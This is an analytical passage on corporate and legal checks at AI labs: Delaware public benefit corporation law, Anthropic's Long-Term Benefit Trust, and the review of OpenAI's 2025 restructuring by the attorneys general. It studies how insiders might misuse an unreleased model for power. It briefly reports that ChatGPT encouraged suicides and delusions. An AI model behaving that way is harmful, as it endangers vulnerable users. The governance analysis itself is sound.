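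These rules help directors resist investors. A stockholder who sued because a safety test had delayed a profitable product would very probably lose. The rules do much less to restrain insiders, because they widen the discretion of the people in charge. A director who takes the company's money for himself loses the statute's protection, but he would have none at an ordinary company either. It is unclear whether a director who wanted political power for himself or a friend would count as "interested" if no money changed hands.

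### Reports and lawsuits

A PBC must give its stockholders a statement, at least every two years, on how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress, then assesses the company against them. The company need not publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its certificate or bylaws require this. Stockholders may learn about the company's general conduct from the statement, but they are unlikely to learn that an executive has been running an unreleased model for his own purposes.

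Under Section 367, stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty only if together they own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the shares trade on a national exchange, a holding worth $2 million is enough when that is less than 2%. In a private PBC worth $100 billion, the plaintiffs would need $2 billion of stock. If the same company went public, they would need only $2 million, which many investment funds and some long-serving employees could supply.

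The 2% ownership threshold applies to suits "to enforce the balancing requirement". On a plain reading, a stockholder who sues because an executive stole from the company is enforcing the ordinary duty of loyalty and does not need a 2% stake. The threshold would matter more if an insider had used a model to gain influence without affecting the company's finances. A stockholder might then have to argue that the directors had neglected the public, which would require the 2% stake.

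Unlike charity law, the statute gives the attorney general no role in enforcing the balancing duty. Israel said he knew of no way for the public to enforce it either. In 2025 Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* reported that no Delaware PBC had ever been held liable for failing to pursue its mission, and that legal scholars could not find a single case of anyone enforcing a public benefit. This lack of cases is weak evidence about how well PBCs behave, because few people are allowed to sue and most of them invested to make money.

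### *Drakes Landing*

Delaware's Court of Chancery issued its first written ruling on the duties of a PBC's directors on July 29, 2026, thirteen years after the state created this type of corporation. The case concerned a rescue loan that could give two investment funds control of a small lender.

MPower Financing, a PBC that helps international students pay for their education, was running short of cash in early 2025, and its loans required it to keep at least $17 million on hand. As Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) recounts, two funds that held about $109 million of its debt and a quarter of its common stock offered new money in return for the right to convert debt into shares at $2.25 each. The shares had been valued at $15.50 in 2021. Conversion would raise the funds' stake to about 85%, and a separate agreement let them name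 a majority of the board. One fund's two representatives on the board took no part in the vote. Three independent directors hired advisers, looked for a better offer and approved the deal.

Other stockholders sued. Under Delaware law, directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best price reasonably available, a rule known as *Revlon* after a 1986 case. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that the rule cannot bind a PBC's directors, because they must balance the price against other interests. He left open whether judges should still examine such a sale more closely than an everyday decision.

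Cook dismissed the claims under section 365. The stockholders had conceded that the three directors were independent and criticized only the search for a better price. Cook held that the stockholders needed to allege facts showing that the directors had failed to inform themselves about all three interests in the statute. Cooley points out that the defendants won because nobody had alleged a failure to balance those interests, not because they had proved that the committee balanced them well.

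Lawyers who advise companies welcomed the ruling. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, conclude that section 365 works as a business judgment rule written into statute. Cook also thought he would "almost certainly" have dismissed the case under a separate provision, which since 2025 has protected certain deals that disinterested directors approve in good faith and without gross negligence. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, expect PBC boards to have significant protection if they are informed and disinterested and act with a rational purpose. Amy Simmerman had helped design Anthropic's trust three years earlier.

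The ruling could help an insider who openly sought control of a PBC. If independent directors studied and approved his proposal, stockholders could not defeat it merely by showing that he had paid too little. They would have to show that the directors had not informed themselves about the public benefit or the people affected, and outsiders rarely know what a board discussed. Cook twice noted that the MPower stockholders had not used their legal right to demand company records before suing.

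*Drakes Landing* would not help an insider who acted in secret. Directors who approved a deal without knowing what the insider would receive would not be informed, and he could not count as disinterested if he voted on it himself.

### Leaving PBC status

A PBC can also give up that status. When Delaware introduced the form in 2013, an existing company needed approval from 90% of each class of its shares to adopt it, according to Wilson Sonsini, the law firm that later advised Anthropic on its trust. The legislature lowered this to two-thirds of the voting stock in 2015. Giving up the status also took a two-thirds vote until 2020, when the legislature removed both requirements. Either change now follows the ordinary rule for amending a charter, which requires a majority of the outstanding shares unless the company's charter sets a higher threshold, according to a summary on JD Supra.

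The change was meant to make the form more attractive, and for most companies it probably did. It also lets a founder with 51% of the votes provide the entire stockholder vote needed to end the company's public duties. Under Delaware's general law, the board must first propose the amendment, so independent directors could still refuse, and the founder would then need to replace them.

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has already dropped the equivalent status in Nevada. Musk incorporated it there in 2023 as a benefit corporation with the purpose of having a positive effect on society and the environment. Nevada's reporting rules are stricter than Delaware's. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* explains that xAI had to have an outsider assess its compliance every year and publish a report. xAI gave up the status in May 2024, while Musk was in litigation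 with OpenAI. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relays a CNBC report based on state records, describes the change as quiet, and the press did not report it until the following year.

The episode is poor evidence of what Anthropic would do, because Nevada's law differs from Delaware's and xAI's reasons are not known. But it shows how little protection benefit corporation status offers when a company's founder no longer wants it. People who relied on xAI's public purpose had no contractual rights to enforce, as outside investors usually do.

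### A different kind of stockholder

In its 2023 statement introducing the Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic accepted that being a public benefit corporation was not enough, because the form permits directors to consider the public but does not make them answer to it. Only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, and directors often receive stock as pay, so they have reasons to favor the stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic worried that AI might do very large harm to people who have no contract with the company and so cannot bargain over it.

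Anthropic's solution was to create "a different kind of stockholder". The company had included an early version, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, in its first investment agreements in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and before then the company had lawyers look for weaknesses and redesign it. Morley, Berger and Simmerman published the lawyers' own account, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, in October 2023.

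The LTBT is a purpose trust under Delaware law, which means that its trustees use the trust's property to achieve a stated aim rather than manage it for particular people, as they would in an ordinary trust. The aim matches Anthropic's own, and the trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company combines the pursuit of profit with its mission and the interests of the people it affects. Five trustees make the decisions. A separate institution in Delaware performs a few administrative tasks that keep the trust under that state's law.

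The trustees' power comes from Class T stock, a small special class of shares that carries little financial value but entitles them to elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. That number was to rise from one of the five directors to two and then three. The company's certificate set the last increase for May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. A reader quotes this clause in a comment on the forum copy of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Anthropic raised money so quickly that the trustees gained the right to a second seat in July 2024 and a third in November.

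The power to elect a majority of the board is the trust's strongest restraint on investors and insiders. Holders of certain preferred shares elected one of the other two directors, and holders of voting common stock, including the founders, elected the second. Three trust-elected directors could outvote these two and replace the chief executive. The trustees cannot tell the directors they elect how to vote, because directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders. But the trustees can choose people they expect to be independent and remove those who prove not to be.

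Anthropic introduced the trust mainly as a check on commercial pressure. It did not expect the trustees to interfere in everyday business, and suggested that they would concentrate on long-range questions, such as how to ensure that managers had reason to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market. Neither Anthropic's statement nor the lawyers' account discusses an executive who diverts a model to his own ends. But the trust's purpose is broad enough to cover him, because his private gain is not part of the balance that the trustees must protect.

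### What the trustees can find out

Anthropic must notify the trustees before it takes certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 analysis by the blogger Zach Stein-Perlman, reports, for example, that from July 2024 the trustees were to have five calendar days to intervene before Anthropic sold or transferred stock carrying at least half of the total votes. Stein-Perlman would have preferred a threshold of 2% but acknowledged that he did not know how inconvenient that would be.

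The difference could matter if control changed hands gradually. A buyer who acquired 10% of the votes on each of six occasions would end up with 60% without any single purchase reaching the threshold. Other protections in the certificate might cover such purchases, but the notice rule alone is better suited to a single large sale. Notice also gives the trustees no veto. They could use the five days to question the directors and, if necessary, replace the ones they had elected, provided they had already found suitable replacements.

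A separate agreement lets the trustees request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse in some cases, such as to protect customers' confidential information or avoid a clearly disproportionate expense. The right applies to executives as well as to transactions with investors. If the trustees heard that a senior researcher was using an unreleased model at night, they could ask for the access records.

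But somebody would first have to tell the trustees. The advance-notice rule applies to actions by the company, and an insider who secretly runs a model would not ask the board to approve it. The trustees do not work at Anthropic, so in practice they depend on its staff for warnings, as OpenAI's outside directors did in 2023.

### Who chooses the trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have elected their own successors. Trustees serve one-year terms, which the lawyers present as a way to make them reassess one another often. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views, but need not follow them.

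This arrangement keeps investors from choosing the trustees. The chief executive cannot openly choose them either, but he retains some influence. Because terms are short, if a majority of trustees want to preserve a good relationship with the company, they can decline to renew a troublesome colleague's appointment within a year without accusing him of anything. OpenAI's nonprofit board had a similar weakness in 2023, because its members also chose one another.

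Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, which removes the most obvious incentive to side with investors or employees. Friendship or shared beliefs may still influence them. A trustee might sincerely conclude that humanity would be safer with Anthropic's founders in charge than with anyone else, and could then approve giving them a great deal of power.

Delaware's purpose trust statute lets the founding agreement name the people who can enforce it. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's agreement names the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. Stein-Perlman first feared that these parties could use enforcement to subvert the trust. In a later comment on the forum copy, he reported that someone independent had told him the arrangement was normal in Delaware and would matter only if the trustees broke the rules, though he had not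 confirmed this.

Even on that reassuring view, the enforcers are an odd group. The company can sue trustees who exceed their powers, but the executives who run it would have little reason to sue trustees who were too lenient with them. Large investors might sue, particularly if an insider were damaging the company's value, so an outside investor could end up protecting the trust's public purpose against the founders. Neither of the 2023 accounts gives the attorney general or an ordinary member of the public a role in enforcement.

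### Appointments and vacancies

The first trustees came from policy research, global health and AI safety. Neil Buddy Shah, who ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was the chair. The others were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US.

Two of the five trustees left within about seven months, so for a time three people held powers that Anthropic had designed for five. Matheny left in December 2023, and Christiano resigned before he joined the US government's AI Safety Institute in April 2024. Christiano's seat was still empty when TIME wrote about the trust at the end of May, and Stein-Perlman later complained that neither man had a successor.

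The trustees were slow to use those powers. They were due to elect their first director in the autumn of 2023, but Anthropic did not announce their choice until late May 2024. They chose Jay Kreps, the co-founder and chief executive of the data company Confluent, and later elected Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. In January 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced that Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms, Shah credited them with helping to appoint "board members like Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings". If the trustees had elected only those two by then, they had gone more than a year without using their right to elect a third.

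There may have been good reasons for the delay, since suitable directors for a company like Anthropic are scarce and a hurried choice could be worse than an empty seat. But the founders and investors faced a weaker check in the meantime. The trustees had chosen only two of the five directors, who would have needed a third vote from one of the others in a dispute with the chief executive.

The January announcement also introduced a new trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court and the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. By then, Shah was the only original trustee left. Cuéllar's legal experience could be useful if the trustees ever have to decide whether an executive has broken the company's rules. The existing trustees chose him after consulting Anthropic, as is the usual procedure. By the time the company filed to go public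 later that year, its board had grown to seven members.

### Changing the trust without the trustees

Anthropic provided three ways to change the trust so that it could correct mistakes in an untested design. The trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough majority of stockholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent, which Morley and colleagues call a "failsafe" that protects stockholders against the trustees.

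Neither 2023 account gave the size of that majority. Stein-Perlman found the figures a year later, when he obtained the certificate of incorporation from the state of Delaware. Until November 2025, stockholders could reach the required level by either of two methods:

- holders of 75% of all the votes could approve the change, leaving out the Class T stock; or
- the founders, the first-round ("Series A") investors and the other voting preferred stockholders could each approve it by a majority of their own shares.

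From November 2025, the first method required 85%. The second required approval from the holders of 75% of the founders' voting shares, half of the Series A shares and 75% of the other voting preferred stock.

The founders had a large say in whether the trust survived. If they held 20% of the votes in December 2025, all other stockholders together would have fallen short of the 85% threshold. The alternative method also needed the founders' approval, so investors could not have dismantled the trust against the founders' wishes. The founders could not have done it alone either, because they would have needed the support of most of the preferred stock. The thresholds therefore protect the trust well when founders and investors disagree, but poorly when they agree, as Altman and Microsoft did at OpenAI in November 2023.

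The certificate also required approval from at least 75% of the board for such an amendment. On a full board of five, that meant four directors, so two trust-elected directors could together block the change. This is a serious obstacle for an insider who wants to get rid of the trustees. But the protection depended on those seats being filled, and in the summer of 2024 Kreps appears to have been the only trust-elected director.

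The board requirement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of a change that stockholders can make by themselves. Stein-Perlman suggested that the description might refer to the Trust Agreement, the private contract that sets out how the trust works, whereas the certificate governs the Class T stock. Morley and colleagues wrote that both documents use the same amendment procedures. If so, changing the agreement might also require the directors' approval, but outsiders could not confirm this without its text. Stein-Perlman also found a clause that seemed to forbid Anthropic from disempowering the trust while the Class T stock existed. He doubted this reading because it would make the amendment rules largely unnecessary.

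### The criticism of 2024

Stein-Perlman had made his main objection in May 2024, before he saw the certificate. He argued on his blog, AI Lab Watch, that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked. Amazon and Google had together invested about $6 billion, and if a few investors held most of the votes, they might easily reach a supermajority. Even if they never used it, trustees who expected to lose their powers might avoid a confrontation.

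Stein-Perlman also objected to the secrecy. He reasoned that Anthropic could have published the percentages without revealing anything commercially sensitive, so it had probably withheld them because they looked bad. He wanted Anthropic to publish the Trust Agreement, or let an independent reader examine it, and to announce any important change. He did not insist that the trustees have as much power as possible.

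The certificate weakened Stein-Perlman's inference about motive because it contained no obvious trap, which he called a small positive sign. In later comments he tentatively described the stockholder thresholds as reasonable, although he could not tell who held the voting shares. Some investors held non-voting stock, so the size of their investments revealed little about their influence. His complaint about the agreement itself still stood, since it remained unpublished and he thought it probably mattered more than the certificate.

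Anthropic publicly defended itself by pointing to the trust's novelty. In 2023 it had called the LTBT an experiment and said it was not yet ready to recommend the design to others. The company argued that such a design is rarely right at the first attempt, so somebody had to be able to repair it, and that the required majorities would rise with the stakes. This is a good reason to have an amendment procedure, but not to keep its terms private. Amodei told TIME that Anthropic's "checks and balances" made a crisis like OpenAI's much harder to imagine there. Israel and the incorporation papers that TIME reviewed gave the dates when the trustees would gain more seats, which answered one of the open questions.

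Other critics doubted that even a well-drafted structure of this kind would work. A reader of Stein-Perlman's post argued that few boards are very effective in practice, and that outsiders should presume this one was not until they saw strong evidence that it was. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had lost their seats on OpenAI's board, wrote in *The Economist* that self-regulation would be unenforceable under the pressure of enormous profits, and that governments had to play an active part.

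Israel's assurance to investors is hard to reconcile with the hopes that Anthropic placed in the trust. Once the trustees have filled a majority of the board seats, their directors can dismiss the chief executive, as OpenAI's board did. The trustees would have to choose and perhaps replace directors before any vote, which might prevent a hasty decision. It would also give the chief executive time to rally his staff, many of whom own stock, and the investors whose votes could change the trust.

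## The attorneys general review OpenAI's restructuring, 2024 to 2025

In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board found that it could not dismiss the chief executive against the wishes of his staff and investors. A year later OpenAI proposed to end the board's legal control of the business. The directors could not decide this alone, because the nonprofit held its control for a charitable purpose and the attorneys general of Delaware and California could each go to court to protect that purpose.

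### Why two states were involved

Delaware had authority because OpenAI's founders had incorporated the charity there. The state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, acts for the charity's beneficiaries, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She could sue to stop a transaction or, since the Kirby case, to remove a disloyal director. The advocacy group Public Citizen reminded her that she could also seek to revoke a corporation's charter for abuse. This was a serious threat because OpenAI would then have had to give up its assets, though it was hard to imagine her carrying it out.

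California had authority because OpenAI operated and kept its assets there. The state's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act covers charities from other states that do business or hold property in California. But the law of the state where a corporation was incorporated normally governs its internal affairs, such as its bylaws and board meetings. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which dozens of California charities and labor groups joined, argued that California had the closer connection to the assets because OpenAI had built them up there.

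OpenAI declined to argue the point while cooperating with both offices. In October 2025 it signed the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which describes the nonprofit as a charity under California's supervision but defines the directors' duties by Delaware law. California can therefore take OpenAI's directors to court, but the judge may well apply Delaware's more flexible standards to their conduct.

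### California's powers and time limits

Section 5913 of California's Corporations Code requires a charity to notify the attorney general 20 days before it disposes of all or substantially all of its assets, unless the deal is part of its regular activities. The California Department of Justice's *Notices and Requests to the Attorney General* sets the threshold at 75% of the assets' value and counts related deals together. If a charity with $100 billion in assets moved $40 billion in March and another $40 billion in May under a single plan, it would have to give notice of the whole $80 billion. The charity does not need the attorney general's consent, so an attorney general who objects has to sue. Section 5914, by contrast, requires a nonprofit that runs a hospital to get the attorney general's written consent before it sells a material amount of its assets to a for-profit company.

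The charities argued that OpenAI should have given such notice in 2019, before moving its staff and technology into the capped-profit partnership. OpenAI answered that it had reported the change to the attorney general, but the report it cited dates from November 2020, about 20 months after the announcement. It is also uncertain whether section 5913 binds a charity incorporated in Delaware. The Government Code, which contains the powers described next, expressly names out-of-state charities.

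The attorney general can investigate before he sues. He may order a charity's directors, its agents or any "other person" to testify under oath and produce records, so long as he is trying to establish whether the charity is carrying out its purposes. He could question an OpenAI engineer who had been running an unreleased model, even if the engineer was not a director and owed the charity no fiduciary duty.

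If the investigation turns up a breach, California's attorney general can sue to enforce the charitable purpose, recover property or remove a director for fraud. Under section 12598 of California's Government Code, he can also recover his legal costs from the defendants, including individuals, and revoke the charity's registration. The California Legislature (2015) also lists powers to issue cease-and-desist orders, impose civil penalties and seek injunctions. Under section 12591, a court cannot modify or end a charitable trust unless the attorney general is a party to the case, so two private litigants cannot change a charity's obligations by settling with each other.

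Section 12596 of California's Government Code gives the attorney general ten years from the date a claim arose to sue a charity, its directors or its officers. The same limit applies to anyone who aids or abets a violation of the Act. If the 2019 transfer was a breach when it took place, he has until 2029.

The time limit for suing over self-dealing is much shorter if the charity discloses the transaction. Once someone files a full written notice of a director's interested transaction, challengers have two years to sue, and nobody can obtain a remedy if the attorney general approves the deal. This rewards disclosure, because the two-year period never starts if the director hides the transaction. But a busy attorney general's office can lose its claim by overlooking a notice.

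### The plan to end nonprofit control

Jennings opened her review on October 9, 2024, after press reports that OpenAI planned to restructure. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, and disclosed the review in a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, as Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) reported. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, was conducting his own investigation. He said in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that it had lasted a year and a half.

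On December 27, 2024, OpenAI published a plan for a new public benefit corporation to run its business. The nonprofit would exchange its interest for shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers, and would "pursue charitable initiatives in sectors such as healthcare, education and science", according to the NZ Herald. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025) objected that a charity may abandon its purpose only under specific conditions, which probably did not exist here. Grants to hospitals and schools differ from overseeing the development of AGI.

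The plan also raised a problem of loyalty, because Altman was both a director of the charity that would give up control and the chief executive of the business it controlled. The charity's board, which had dismissed him in 2023, would have lost the power to do so again.

### Musk's bid and the price of control

Musk's lawyer had urged both attorneys general to let outside investors bid for the nonprofit's stake. In February 2025 Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. Altman rejected the offer at once.

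The bid mattered because control of a lab like OpenAI is very hard to value. An appraiser could use forecasts to estimate the value of the nonprofit's claim on profits above the investors' caps, but there was no market for its power over the company. Unlike the Kirby siblings, OpenAI's directors could hardly have defended a price below $97.4 billion by arguing that no other buyer would pay more. The charities asked Bonta to treat the bid as a minimum and to make sure any valuation included the right to direct OpenAI's operations.

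Musk's offer was about 62% of the $157 billion valuation investors gave all of OpenAI in October 2024, and about 32% of the $300 billion valuation they gave it the following spring. The second comparison is fairer because investors were already discussing the $300 billion valuation when he made the bid.

There were good reasons to doubt the offer. Musk owned a rival lab, so he may have been willing to pay extra to weaken a competitor. His lawyers soon said that he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI dropped its plan. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action*, a letter to Bonta in May 2025, OpenAI called the bid a sham. A tactical offer can still be evidence of value if the bidder would have had to pay once it was accepted, but a charity does not have to sell to the highest bidder. The fear that had led OpenAI's founders to refuse Musk control in 2017 was still a reasonable ground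 for turning him down.

If the nonprofit kept control, however, nobody needed to put a price on that control. OpenAI made this argument in its letter to Bonta ten days after changing its plan.

### The reversal of May 2025

In their petition of April 9, 2025, the charities argued that Altman's return in 2023 proved the nonprofit's board could no longer protect its assets. They also complained that OpenAI had amended its purpose to drop the commitment to open-source research, and asked for a forensic accounting. Later that month, former OpenAI employees and Nobel laureates urged both attorneys general to block the plan (Konnath 2025, *Ex-OpenAI Workers, Nobel Laureates Back Musk OpenAI Fight*).

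On May 5 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would remain in control. Jennings's office credited "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI also mentioned its talks with civic leaders. The attorneys general probably do not deserve all the credit, because Musk's bid had made a sale of control more expensive and his lawsuit had made it riskier. But they were the only critics who could sue without first proving standing.

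Under the new plan, the nonprofit could appoint the public benefit corporation's directors and remove them at any time. The plan would still remove the caps on investors' profits. Unless the new company's certificate provided otherwise, its directors would have to balance the mission against profit rather than put the mission first. Not for Private Gain, the group that had organized the former employees' letter, warned both attorneys general that this would make the mission harder to enforce.

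SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, seemed untroubled by the change. Its finance chief said that from its point of view "nothing has really changed", according to the newsletter Obsolete. This reaction is significant because SoftBank had negotiated the right to take money back if OpenAI failed to restructure.

In its May 15 letter, OpenAI defended both its past conduct and the new plan. It said that the nonprofit's charitable assets were mainly its financial interests in the business, which nobody had diverted, and that the nonprofit had received fair value for the technology it transferred in 2019. It argued that employees' equity served the mission by attracting talent, and compared itself to the Mozilla Foundation, a charity that owns the company behind the Firefox browser. These are reasonable answers to a charge that insiders took the charity's money, but they do little to address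 control, which the petition had counted as a separate asset.

OpenAI also warned that, without the restructuring, AGI might end up "in the hands of a few powerful individuals and entities", meaning its competitors. It answered the same concern about its own executives by saying that the nonprofit would control the company, but nonprofit control had not been enough to restrain them in 2023.

### What each side could threaten

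OpenAI was short of time. SoftBank had agreed to invest $30 billion but could claw back $10 billion if the restructuring did not go ahead, and OpenAI told Bonta that its recent investments were conditional on "near-term structure changes". The attorneys general could therefore put pressure on OpenAI without winning a lawsuit, because an injunction that outlasted the investors' deadlines could have cost OpenAI a third of SoftBank's money even if OpenAI won the case years later.

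The same deadlines gave OpenAI an argument against delay. An attorney general has a duty to protect a charity's assets, and the nonprofit's main asset would lose value if OpenAI lost the money. OpenAI added that many potential investors had declined because of its structure. Obsolete contrasted this with a press report that the October 2024 funding round was oversubscribed. Both could be true, but a company that turns investors away is in less danger than OpenAI's lawyers implied in their letter.

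OpenAI had also accepted these funding conditions. An insider who wants a charity to approve a restructuring can raise money that depends on completing it by a deadline, then present refusal as reckless. If regulators approved restructurings because of such deadlines, they would encourage others to create them.

OpenAI could also threaten to leave California. The Wall Street Journal reported that its executives had discussed leaving if they could not restructure. Altman denied using the threat and said he had told Bonta two weeks before the settlement that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if Bonta sued. Obsolete compared the two accounts, which are difficult to reconcile unless Altman's position differed from his colleagues'.

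Delaware would have kept its authority over OpenAI after a move, and California's covers any charity that does business in the state, so leaving would not have put OpenAI beyond the law. The risk to Bonta was mainly political. The agreement he signed credits OpenAI with thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars a year in benefits to California, which are irrelevant to whether a charity's directors are loyal. In return, OpenAI agreed to keep its headquarters in the state. But the pledge is subject to both boards' fiduciary duties, and OpenAI can move if the nonprofit gives 21 days' notice before consenting.

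In September 2025, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and delusions, the attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board that the deaths were "unacceptable". They added that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that their offices would enforce this. They were claiming that charity law covered how the company treated the public as well as how it used the charity's money. A court might not agree, but the claim would be useful against an insider who used a model for private ends without taking any money.

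OpenAI gave California formal notice on October 10 and 13, and the two sides signed their agreement on October 27. The notice came so late that the statutory period cannot have affected the negotiations much. The next day Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection and OpenAI completed the restructuring. Microsoft, which could also have blocked it, agreed in return for new partnership terms and a stake worth $135 billion. The nonprofit received about 26% of the new company, worth $130 billion, and kept control subject to conditions on safety, board membership and reporting.

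### An independent charity

The charities had asked Bonta to make OpenAI transfer its charitable assets to one or more nonprofits with entirely separate boards. Their model was Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s. Blue Cross eventually gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*.

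OpenAI objected that the health cases rested on a statute that did not cover it, and that its nonprofit was not converting. It had a point about the statute, because an attorney general whose consent is required can demand an independent foundation as a condition, while Bonta would have had to persuade a judge to order one. The second objection was sound only after the May reversal, because the original plan would have reduced the nonprofit to a grant-maker much like the Blue Cross foundations, except that OpenAI's own directors would still have run it.

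An independent charity would have had advantages. Its directors would have owed nothing to Altman, and they could have used perhaps $130 billion to fund safety research or campaign for regulation. Obsolete suggested that they could lobby for binding limits on advanced AI and so also influence OpenAI's competitors.

If the charity had held only money and ordinary shares, it could not have stopped an executive from misusing a model or removed the directors who let him. Blue Cross was a useful precedent for protecting the public's money, but it did not address the risk of managers using a company to take over a country, which nobody feared from a health insurer. Giving the nonprofit's controlling votes to an independent board as well would have suited OpenAI better. The petition's request for the transfer of all charitable assets was broad enough to include this. Investors who had objected to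 control by the existing board would presumably have resisted control by people they didn't know even more.

### Negotiating or suing

The attorneys general chose to negotiate, and the strongest reason was speed. The Kirby litigation had lasted years, and OpenAI's business was changing by the month. Jennings and Bonta would also have risked losing in court, because OpenAI had an independent valuation of the 2019 transfer and a board on which most directors were not employees, both of which matter a good deal under Delaware law. A judge who ruled for the states might have stopped the restructuring but would have hesitated to design a safety committee. Negotiating allowed the attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in control and obtain conditions that a court might never have ordered.

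The public learned very little from the settlement, which produced no sworn testimony or findings, as a trial would have, on whether OpenAI's insiders had improperly gained from the charity. Bonta relied on information that OpenAI supplied. Orson Aguilar, one of the petition's leaders, told CalMatters that the nonprofit still operated under the influence of the business it was supposed to oversee. The nonprofit and company boards were to have almost the same members, so a stronger settlement would have required more directors with no role at the company.

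Obsolete argued that the law permitted the restructuring only if OpenAI could show that it would serve the mission better than the existing structure, and that the attorneys general had declined to enforce that requirement for political reasons. Both attorneys general are elected, and OpenAI is powerful. But the risk of losing in court can also explain their concessions. Still, the judge in Musk's case had indicated that she could block the restructuring if he had standing. The attorneys general clearly had standing, so their threat to sue was credible, and with SoftBank's deadline approaching they could probably have held out for more independent directors without suing.

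The attorneys general gave up less than a private litigant usually does in a settlement. Bonta's promise not to object depends on OpenAI having disclosed every material fact, so it could lapse if a director had concealed a personal interest in the deal. He also reserved his other rights, and California sued OpenAI in 2026. The ten-year limit also leaves time to act on older conduct, but a judge will be less willing to unwind the restructuring with each year that new investors buy shares in reliance on it.

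## What OpenAI promised the attorneys general in October 2025

The attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead in return for about twenty promises. OpenAI's promises to California are in a 28-clause memorandum, and its promises to Delaware are in Jennings's Statement of No Objection. The two documents are much the same, except that California also wanted notice before OpenAI moved its headquarters.

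The only parties to the memorandum were the nonprofit and the California Attorney General (2025), and a deputy general counsel from OpenAI's operating company signed for the nonprofit. OpenAI Group did not sign, although many of the clauses describe how it will behave. If OpenAI Group broke one, California would probably have to pursue the nonprofit, which would then have to use its own powers to make OpenAI Group comply.

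### The new owners and the end of the profit cap

When the restructuring closed, the nonprofit held about 26% of OpenAI Group and Microsoft about 27%. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI. Altman reportedly took no equity, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

All of these owners hold ordinary stock with no cap on returns, so the nonprofit has lost its claim to profits above the old caps.

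In exchange, the nonprofit received a much larger fixed share. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites a press report that the nonprofit had held only about 2% of the old company, in addition to its right to profits above the caps. At the October 2025 valuation of roughly $500 billion, a 2% stake would have been worth about $10 billion, while the nonprofit's new stake was worth $130 billion. The nonprofit therefore does far better under the new terms if OpenAI becomes a very large company, but it may do worse if OpenAI becomes so profitable that most investors would have reached their caps.

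The nonprofit also received a warrant that entitles it to more stock if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The amount of stock increases with the price. If the number of shares stayed the same, a tenfold rise would value the company at about $5 trillion. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant could yield, so outsiders cannot calculate what the nonprofit gave up.

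In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the nonprofit's loss in the hundreds of billions of dollars. He had argued a week earlier that a fair exchange would leave the nonprofit with more than half of the company. The nonprofit's directors approved the terms unanimously after taking advice from independent financial advisers. Not For Private Gain thought the new package was unlikely to match the old one, but wanted details of the caps and the warrant before judging. Employees with shares were among those who gained when the caps ended. Because two attorneys general reviewed the exchange before it happened, a court would be reluctant to treat that gain as capture.

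The nonprofit also lost its special claim on AGI. Altman had told the US Senate in 2023 that AGI was "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and Microsoft's license did not cover it. Microsoft now keeps access to OpenAI's models through 2032, even if OpenAI builds AGI before then. It also keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030, or until an independent panel confirms that OpenAI has built AGI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. This access might make it harder for OpenAI's insiders to keep a breakthrough to themselves. But Microsoft would be protecting its own business, and the published terms do not require it to warn anyone.

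### Class N stock

The nonprofit controls OpenAI Group through a special class of shares called Class N stock. The nonprofit's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them by its own vote, without a stockholders' meeting. These rights do not shrink when the company sells new shares, even if the nonprofit's stake does. Not For Private Gain (2026) estimated that a funding round in March 2026 could have reduced that stake to 22.3%.

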